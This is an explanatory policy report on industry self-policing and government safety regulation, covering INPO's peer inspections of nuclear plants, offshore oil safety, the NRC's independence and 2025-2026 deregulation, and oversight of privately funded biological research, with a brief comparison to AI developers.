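A government that limits risk also needs inspectors who understand the technology, but they are hard to recruit because industry pays more. American nuclear operators have partly solved this problem by inspecting one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation in Atlanta. The industry funds and staffs INPO, which inspects and grades companies. This arrangement is called peer oversight.

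The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission on the accident had just told the industry to police its own standards. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO from 2005 to 2012, describes its origins in a set of slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). American utilities had ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97. Ellis gives much of the credit for INPO to W. S. Lee, an executive at Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that every utility had to join. According to INPO, every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member.

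### An inspection

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) describes the inspections run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the commission considered as a model for the oil industry. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked for other utilities and joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. On site, they watched the staff at work and tested the control-room crew in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would encourage plants to tick boxes.

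INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Only the utility's chief executive and the site's managers learned the results. INPO passed useful lessons on to other plants without naming the site and told the NRC about serious problems.

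Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the heads of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the others. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but was less clear about two of its coal units.

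The grades also affected insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the operators' own sites, could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. It charged less for plants with the best grades. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever tried.

INPO has no legal power to close a plant. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, but the management did not change until after the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down and an industry panel convened by INPO had condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after INPO first reported the problems.

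Inspections have since become lighter at good plants. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), large peer reviews, usually by 18 to 25 people, now alternate with smaller visits. The smaller visits have a basic team of four, and INPO adds people if a plant's performance data suggest a problem. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says that almost 70% of stations are in the category that gets the least attention, and that INPO wants 90% there by 2030. Lighter inspections at good plants leave more inspectors for the worst ones, but the target could also tempt INPO to judge plants generously.

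### Evidence that it works

American reactors have improved greatly since 1979. According to Claims Journal, they ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and over 90% of the time in the late 2000s. Ellis gives similar figures of 63% and 92%. He also reports that emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from seven a year to none, and that workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

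It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. For a master's thesis at MIT, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), Humera Khan built a computer model of how information flows between INPO and the industry, and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that, in the model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But these results follow from the model's assumptions about how plants learn. The obvious check would be to compare members with non-members, but every American operator is a member.

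The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the government also added regulations and increased enforcement after the accident. Operators were gaining experience too, which may explain some of the improvement that Rose and Sweeting found in one set of worldwide records. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so seven a year would cost a plant $70 million.

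Peach Bottom is better evidence of INPO's own influence, because INPO complained before the NRC acted. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, also told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has ties to INPO, where he was working on loan when President Trump nominated him to the NRC in 2025, as Nuclear News reported. But he had also spent nearly 20 years at the NRC, so he knows both organisations well.

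All of this is little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. The United States has had no core damage accident at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island, but its plants have run for only about 4,500 reactor-years in that time, far short of the 30,000 needed to confirm the NRC's goal.

### Why the operators cooperate

Before 1979, each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself", according to officials interviewed for *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. After Three Mile Island, the utilities realised that another bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Well-run companies could no longer ignore badly run ones, even apart from the accident costs they shared under the Price-Anderson Act. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which companies hold one another to a shared standard of conduct.

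This common interest also gives the operators a reason to keep problems quiet. Confidential reports probably make plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but they prevent the public from checking whether a grade is fair. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has sometimes criticised INPO and the NRC for not inspecting plants rigorously enough. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

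Ellis thinks INPO works because chief executives take part, it deals only with nuclear safety, the industry supports it, it holds plants to account and it is independent. Other industries could copy most of that. He then lists four features of nuclear power that they would find harder to reproduce:

- A single crisis changed the whole industry.
- Utilities served different regions and competed little, so helping another company did not cost them customers.
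- Their technology was essentially identical, so an engineer from one plant could judge another, and a solution at one would often work elsewhere.
- They had few trade secrets to hide from visiting inspectors.

A government regulator matters too. *Changing Business as Usual* describes two failures of self-policing without one. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, during the financial crisis, the commission's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". In the second case, political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, and electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

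### The offshore oil industry

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 people in April 2010, the spill commission wanted oil companies to police one another through a safety institute like INPO. The companies could afford it, and one company's accident had damaged them all. The government also owned the oil under the seabed, so it could make membership a condition of drilling.

The oil industry lacked the other conditions. Oil companies ranged from global giants to small independent drillers, and used different equipment in different geology. They also had trade secrets to protect, and worried that cooperating on safety could lead to accusations of breaking competition law. The industry already had a technical body, the American Petroleum Institute (API), but it was also the main lobbyist for oil companies. Industry representatives told the commission that API standards had increasingly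 become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The commission therefore insisted that the new institute be separate from API.

The industry did not follow this advice and instead created the Center for Offshore Safety as part of API in 2011. In 2016, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended an independent body. They said the centre could fill this role if it left API and every company had to join (WorkBoat). The centre's director replied that it had already adopted several of the report's recommendations and said "We'd love for everybody to be a member", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016).

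By 2023, companies responsible for two-thirds of offshore production were taking part, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The report judged that the industry was managing its risks considerably better than in 2010, and credited both new government rules and the industry's own work, though it lacked the data to measure the improvement. It still found no visible, industry-wide commitment to a culture of safety. Companies were wary of sharing data because they feared legal liability. Contractors did at least 80% of the work, and the regulator could not require them to follow its safety management rules.

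The oil industry's crisis may also have been too mild. Three Mile Island helped stop the expansion of American nuclear power for three decades, whereas offshore drilling recovered. An oil company that stayed out of the centre could reasonably expect to keep drilling.

### The reactor startups

Even in nuclear power, new companies are making Ellis's conditions harder to meet. The Department of Energy chose nine companies for a pilot programme that aims to have new kinds of reactor running by 4 July 2026. Camacho found that in April only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, possibly that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join an INPO programme. Two others replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply.

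An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit, because INPO developed its methods for large reactors and the NRC had not yet settled how to oversee very small ones. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that startups question any expense that does not directly help them make money. Newcomers also have not seen INPO make plants more reliable, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape. Place also mentioned trade secrets, and INPO has been signing non-disclosure agreements with developers so that they can talk. Many of the companies exploring new reactors are still years from generating electricity, so it is reasonable for them to wait. But Aalo's test reactor had started a chain reaction by the July deadline, the fourth in the government's programme to do so, according to POWER Magazine's *POWERnews* (2026).

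On 21 July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as an operating member. It is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and expects to complete it in 2030 (TerraPower's *CEO Statement*, 2026). Its membership is encouraging for INPO, but TerraPower was already in the supplier programme and is not one of the nine pilot companies.

Rees's argument applies less well to the startups. An accident at a startup's reactor could hurt every utility, but a startup with one small reactor has much less to lose than a utility with several large ones. Small reactors are also outside the shared insurance pool. If the startups stay out of INPO, the utilities will depend on the safety of companies they cannot inspect. Camacho reports that the NRC is also planning fewer inspections.

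### AI developers and biology laboratories

Neither AI developers nor private biology laboratories meet Ellis's conditions well.

| Condition | Nuclear utilities in 1979 | Offshore oil in 2010 | AI developers | Private biology laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis that threatened every company | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Little competition | Yes | No | No | No |
| Near-identical technology | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
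| Few trade secrets | Yes | No | No | No |

AI developers compete for the same customers and investors, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable training methods. The break-in at Hugging Face was embarrassing but did not threaten to shut down the industry. In the developers' favour, there are few enough leading ones for their chief executives to meet in one room, and their models are similar enough that a safety test for one often works on another.

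Biology laboratories use similar safety cabinets and protective clothing even when they study different organisms. They could share reports of torn gloves and failed airflow alarms without revealing anything about a new drug. But there are many laboratories, and the United States had no reliable count of them in 2017. Without a count, an institute would struggle to list its potential members.

The most serious problem is that biology laboratories have not had a crisis that frightened them into cooperating. Three Mile Island did this for the nuclear industry without killing anyone, but the first such crisis in biology could be a pandemic. Instead of waiting for one, a government could make membership of a self-policing body a condition of a licence, as the spill commission suggested for offshore drilling. Companies that joined only because they had to might be less open with their inspectors,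 but a voluntary body would probably miss some of the most careless companies, because they have the most to hide.

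## Whether a safety regulator stays independent and strict

Peer oversight in nuclear power works partly because a government regulator can close a plant. That power does little good if the regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public (regulatory capture). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a good test of how well a regulator can resist capture, because people have argued for fifty years over whether it is too strict or too lax. Some also propose an AI agency modelled on it.

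### How capture happens

An industry can capture its regulator without bribery, often through things the regulator needs to do its job, such as people who understand reactors. Many of these people learned their trade in the industry or could earn more there, and an inspector who hopes to work for a utility one day has a reason not to quarrel with it.

A regulator also needs information that only the companies have. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, senior managers at the NRC once said that its inspectors see or evaluate 5% of a plant's activities each year. Inspectors concentrate on what matters most, so they watch far more work on emergency generators than on light bulbs. They depend on the company's own records for much of the rest.

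Some regulators let companies do the checking. Since the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has led mock terrorist attacks on American nuclear plants to test their guards. By 2028, the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the agency's new security inspections will need about half the resources of the old ones.

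Politicians can weaken a regulator without changing any rules, because they set its budget and appoint its leaders. Capture by industry is hard to prove, since a regulator that agrees with a company may be right. Some of the best evidence comes from inquiries after accidents, when investigators can read internal documents.

### Fukushima and the 737 MAX

In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The main safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site, but TEPCO did not fix the problem and the regulator did not order it to. In the early 1990s, another Japanese safety body had considered making plants prepare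 for a long power loss, but it decided not to and asked the operators to help write the justification.

Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, says in Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* that "self-inspections" at Fukushima overlooked safety problems. In 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with a new one outside the ministry.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates its checks. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. A US House committee investigated this arrangement after the plane's two crashes and reported in 2020 that about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

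One new system on the aircraft, MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, but FAA officials didn't know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not recover.

Boeing was in a hurry, and the FAA had too few people to notice what Boeing had not told it. Delegation alone does not explain the crashes, because the FAA had also delegated work during the decades when flying became much safer.

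### Why the United States separated promotion from regulation

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) describes an early conflict over Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit. In 1956, the AEC's chairman agreed to attend the groundbreaking ceremony before the agency had finished its safety review. The AEC's expert advisers found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the AEC granted the construction permit anyway. After the reactor reached full power, a cooling problem melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies, though no radiation escaped.

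In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities wanted faster permits, and critics wanted stricter rules. In 1974, Congress split the AEC, giving the regulation of nuclear power to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

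The split did not change attitudes immediately. In 1979, President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in NRC offices. The NRC then became much stricter. It stationed two inspectors at every plant and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

The industry eventually pushed back. In a study that utilities commissioned in 1994, 41% of surveyed plant employees said the NRC had retaliated against them for not doing what it asked. Congress's auditors, by contrast, found in 1997 that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. A year later, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it based its oversight more on risk. In 2000, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades problems by their effect on safety and increases inspections at plants with serious ones.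 Both the industry and a prominent critic of the NRC praised the new system.

Lapses continued under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it keep running until February 2002. In 2011, ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety the Story So Far* reported that the NRC was routinely waiving violations of its fire rules at nearly half of American reactors.

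Strictness at the NRC has therefore risen and fallen instead of declining steadily. It rose after Three Mile Island, the 2001 attacks and Fukushima, and industry and Congress pushed for looser regulation in the quieter years. The regulator stayed strict in large part because of disasters, which is a serious weakness if the first disaster could kill millions of people.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

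In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. By then the NRC's significant rules also had to go through White House review, like those of most other agencies. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that drafts now stay private until the White House agrees to them, and that the president settles any disagreement. Stephen Burns, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, said this had made the process less transparent. The review has also caused delays. The commissioners were ready to publish draft rules for fusion in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing them in February 2026.

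In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. Officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, joined a board steering the NRC's reforms. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House.

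David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that a department lawyer had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors that other agencies had approved. Wright said he had rejected the idea. Another person familiar with the meeting said the lawyer had only proposed reviewing the reactors at the same time.

The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in Trump's first year back in office. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, puts the net loss at about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire people directly, pay them more and award bonuses. By July 2026, it had used only the power to award bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people.

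The Department of Energy, which regulates the reactors in its pilot programme for startups, loosened its own rules with even less scrutiny. Brumfiel's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), published by NPR, revealed that the department had cut more than 750 pages from its safety orders, leaving about a third of the original length. The department had shared the new orders with the companies but not with the public, and published them a month after NPR's report.

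The Department of Energy replaced seven security directives, which ran to more than 500 pages, with a single 23-page order. It also dropped a requirement to make one engineer responsible for each critical safety system. The old rules prohibited most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, but the new ones say that companies "should" avoid them. Each company got a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The team's members report directly to the energy secretary.

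A rulebook can be shortened without being weakened, but Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office under President Biden, called the changes "very clearly a loosening", even though she thinks one of the main radiation rules is worth reconsidering.

Companies in the pilot programme still need an NRC licence to sell electricity commercially. In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use test data and analyses from Energy Department and military projects. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) says the NRC has agreed to greatly limit its reviews of such reactors.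 Burns thinks the real test will be what the NRC does with designs that the other agencies have already approved.

Some of the changes began with Congress rather than Trump. A bipartisan law that took effect in 2019 required the NRC to create a licensing route for any type of reactor. The older rules contain requirements based on water-cooled reactors. One expert told Congress that applying them to other designs was like judging an electric car by the standards for a catalytic converter. The NRC finished the new route, called Part 53, in March 2026, nearly two years before Congress's deadline. It relies more on the risk a reactor poses and less on detailed instructions for building it. This suits new designs, but it also gives more weight to risk calculations, which are hardest to check when a design is new.

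In the same month, the NRC voted to inspect existing plants less. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says this and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%. A typical two-reactor site would go from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. The two inspectors stationed at each plant will stay. Nilsen reports that staff proposed the largest cut, 56%, for inspections of emergency preparedness and the smallest, 30%, for reactor safety.

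The industry had wanted fewer inspections for years. Courthouse News reported during Trump's first term that power companies considered them a financial burden. But the NRC's staff also had evidence that plants had become safer. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that events that raised the risk of core damage had fallen by about 60% since the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns by about half. The average number of more serious inspection findings per year was about 70% lower from 2015 onwards than from 2000 to 2014, partly because the NRC changed how it graded security problems.

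NRC staff also wanted to abolish a team inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems, because it had found nothing serious in ten years. Three of the five commissioners supported keeping a smaller version every three years. The commissioners were less cautious about engineering inspections, and decided to hold them every three years and review the results after 24 months, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Commissioner Bradley Crowell thought a yearly engineering inspection was essential.

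*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes another proposal, a 553-page plan from July. In September, the NRC proposed requiring fewer reports of events that fall short of an emergency, loosening rules on control-room staffing and changing earthquake requirements, according to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026). On 12 November, eleven days before Trump's deadline for finishing the rewrite, the NRC announced a rule narrowing the work of the expert committee that had once warned about Fermi 1.

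### The case for looser rules

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, only two commercial reactors have begun construction and entered operation in the United States since 1978. Slow approval adds to the cost, because a company pays interest on its loans before it can sell electricity. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor got its operating licence six years after its construction permit. The second took 13 years, during which the NRC changed its requirements after the Three Mile Island accident. At Vogtle in Georgia, where the two recent reactors stand, the builders needed licence amendments for 180 small design changes.

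Not building a reactor can also cause deaths, because other power plants run in its place. American coal plants generated about 1,850 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2010. If their pollution killed 13,200 people that year, as Parson's figures suggest, they caused about seven deaths per terawatt-hour. A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year, so using one in place of coal plants would prevent about 56 deaths a year.

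Suppose that severe reactor accidents happen once in 3,700 reactor-years and that each kills 4,000 people, as many as Chernobyl. This is pessimistic, since most severe accidents have killed far fewer. The reactor would still cause only about one death a year on average, or 65 over a 60-year life. A rule that eliminated this risk would do more harm than good if it delayed the reactor by more than 14 months.

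For nuclear power, the argument is a strong reason to count the harm caused by delay. It is weaker when a reactor would replace gas, which pollutes much less than coal, and it would not apply to a technology whose worst accident could kill millions.

Reformers also have a good case against some rules. The NRC has long required plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. The agency said in 2021 that it is generally impossible to tell whether very low doses cause any disease. Huff says companies have often had to reduce exposure by more than is reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation safety expert, agrees that this costs money but does not think it has been a big problem. In July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing the requirement with fixed thresholds. Relaxing it could expose workers to more radiation but would probably have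 little effect on the chance of a meltdown.

The NRC also appears able to work faster without lowering its standards. It completed the technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule, and later announced its third construction permit of 2026 for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026). Some of the improvement began before Trump's order. Judi Greenwald, who runs a pro-nuclear think tank, told Camacho that the NRC was already getting faster and that White House review was slowing it down.

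Regulation explains only part of the shortage of new reactors, though. Reactor orders had slowed before the Three Mile Island accident. In the 2000s, Congress offered loan guarantees and tax incentives, and the NRC's budget rose from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010. Utilities applied to build 28 reactors. Then a recession slowed growth in electricity demand, and cheap shale gas made gas plants a safer investment. Fukushima also renewed public fears. Longstreth and colleagues conclude that the nuclear revival collapsed before it had fully tested the NRC's approach.

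Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the overhaul an experiment to test whether overregulation has held nuclear power back. Government support and demand from AI data centres are growing at the same time, so if companies build many reactors, it will be hard to say how much the looser rules helped. The reformers' explanation will look much weaker if companies build few reactors despite all this help.

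### How to tell a correction from erosion

Relaxing a safety rule can be justified when the rule is stricter than necessary, as seems to be the case with the November rule on the expert committee. A think tank that interviewed regulators and committee members found that the committee's reviews of new designs were valuable, but its reviews of familiar water-cooled reactors were slow and generally not useful. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will now focus on important safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, so it would presumably still review a reactor as unusual as Fermi 1.

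The Energy Department's rewrite looks more like erosion. It was trying to get three reactors running by 4 July 2026, and it showed the new orders to the companies but gave the public no chance to object. Some of the deleted pages may have been useless, but outsiders could not check which ones before the department began using the new orders.

The inspection cuts are harder to judge. Plants became safer under the old inspections, which may have been part of the reason. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", though the employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Industry averages can also hide one badly run plant, such as Davis-Besse.

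Waiting for an accident would be a poor test of whether the cuts had made reactors less safe. Even if the cuts doubled the rate of core damage from one in 20,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, the country's 95 reactors would have a 91% chance of getting through the next decade without core damage, compared with 95% at the old rate.

Near misses would provide an earlier warning. If the plants normally had eight a year and the true rate rose to twelve, one year with twelve could easily be bad luck, since at the old rate there would be about an 11% chance of at least that many. The chance of at least 36 over three years would be only about 1% or 2% at the old rate. But the September proposal to reduce reporting could make near misses harder to count.

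The number of problems inspectors record would be a poor measure, because the NRC has also raised the threshold for recording them. A lower number could mean safer plants or less inspection. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* warns that some problems will now appear only in the companies' own records. An outside team could check this by inspecting a few randomly chosen plants under the old rules and counting the problems that the lighter inspections missed.

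It also matters whether the NRC decides in advance which results would make it reverse the cuts. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver supports the cuts but says the NRC could adjust inspections again if safety declined significantly. Crowell asked the staff to explain by the end of 2026 which results would show that the changes had harmed oversight. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress asked the NRC what decline in performance would make it restore a rule. The cuts will look like a correction if the NRC names a threshold and brings back inspections when plants cross it, but finding reasons to ignore the threshold would be strong evidence of erosion.

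## Privately funded biological research and DNA synthesis

No American agency licenses every biology laboratory the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial power reactor, whoever owns it. A laboratory's legal duties depend mostly on which microbes it keeps and whether it takes federal money, so a company that pays for its own research can legally do experiments for which a university would lose its grants.

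### How oversight came to follow federal money

In the early 1970s, some of the scientists developing gene splicing worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that a few experiments should wait, but that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab.

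The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into the NIH Guidelines in June 1976. NIH could not pass laws, so it made the Guidelines a condition of its grants. Each institution had to set up a local committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee, to review the work. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding.

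When the Guidelines were issued, they covered almost everyone who was splicing genes. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, had opened only two months earlier. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to industry, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Many companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily.

Some cities went further. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made the Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city that spliced genes, including private ones. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest biotechnology centres, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

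The Guidelines still work in much the same way. They bind institutions that receive NIH support and cover research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, according to a summary by NIH (2026). Institutions must report significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately if someone may have been exposed to a microbe in a high-containment laboratory. Since June 2025, the local committees have had to publish their minutes, as NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* explains.

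### Rules that reach a private laboratory

The main federal rules that apply regardless of funding are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress wrote in response to two crimes. In 1995 an Ohio man with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supply company, and Congress regulated transfers of dangerous microbes. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress also required anyone who merely possessed such microbes to register.

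The programme covers about 60 pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, plague and Ebola. Laboratories that keep them must register, accept inspections and submit their staff to FBI background checks. Keeping them without registering is a crime. Certain experiments, such as making a listed microbe resistant to the drugs used to treat it, need prior approval.

But the list leaves out many microbes that make people ill, including those that cause tuberculosis, AIDS and dengue, and the ordinary form of the virus that causes Covid-19. A private laboratory that works only with unlisted microbes must still protect its employees under workplace safety law, and it needs a permit to import infectious material, but no general federal law requires it to get a licence or tell the government what it is studying.

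### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small Californian city of Reedley, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in lab coats, about a thousand mice, and refrigerators full of vials. The occupant, Prestige Biotech, had taken over the goods of a company that sold pregnancy and Covid tests.

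Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later counted at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels, including those that cause AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. They found no evidence of select agents but did not test the vials. A House committee criticised the lack of testing in 2023, because local officials had described a freezer labelled "Ebola", and reported that those officials had struggled for months to get federal help. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with selling misbranded tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, not with possessing pathogens.

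There is no public evidence that anyone at Reedley was making a pathogen more dangerous. The laboratory looks more like a badly run test-kit business than a secret research programme, so the case is weak evidence about the risk of a man-made pandemic, but much stronger evidence that a private laboratory can keep infectious material without the authorities knowing. The owner might not have applied for a licence even if the law had required one, but operating without it would have been an offence, and inspectors could have closed the laboratory on that ground alone.

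### The July 2026 policy

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new policy on dangerous biological research. The result, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This means research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

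1. The agent becomes more harmful. (This includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.)
2. Immunity or a vaccine works less well against it.
3. It resists treatment or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. It can infect different species or tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
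7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The new policy covers any agent that meets the definition, whereas earlier American policies relied more on lists of agents.

A scientist applying for a federal grant must first decide whether the project meets the definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the project might meet it, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the project then asks for a fuller assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that none of the seven outcomes occurs.

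A single government-wide review body examines the plan and advises the agency, if possible within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, although the funding agencies set up the body and some members will be officials. This still separates funding from oversight more than NIH's biosafety rules do, since NIH both funds research and oversees it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once promoted and regulated nuclear power.

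After the work begins, the institution's committee reviews it at least once a year. If the work starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. A violation by one scientist may also count against the whole institution. Every grant must state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue violators for fraud.

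The first step is the weakest, because scientists classify their own work. The review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. If it audits the full 25% at random, a scientist who wrongly answers "no" on four proposals has a 68% chance of facing at least one audit. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit far fewer.

### Where the policy stops

None of this stops a company from doing the same research with its own money. The policy only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar precautions, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take new legislation. Trump's 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, but fourteen months later the policy left the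 matter to a working group.

Universities with federal grants must check all their life sciences research against the definition and, once a year, report any privately funded projects that meet it to their main federal funder. But the policy does not forbid those projects.

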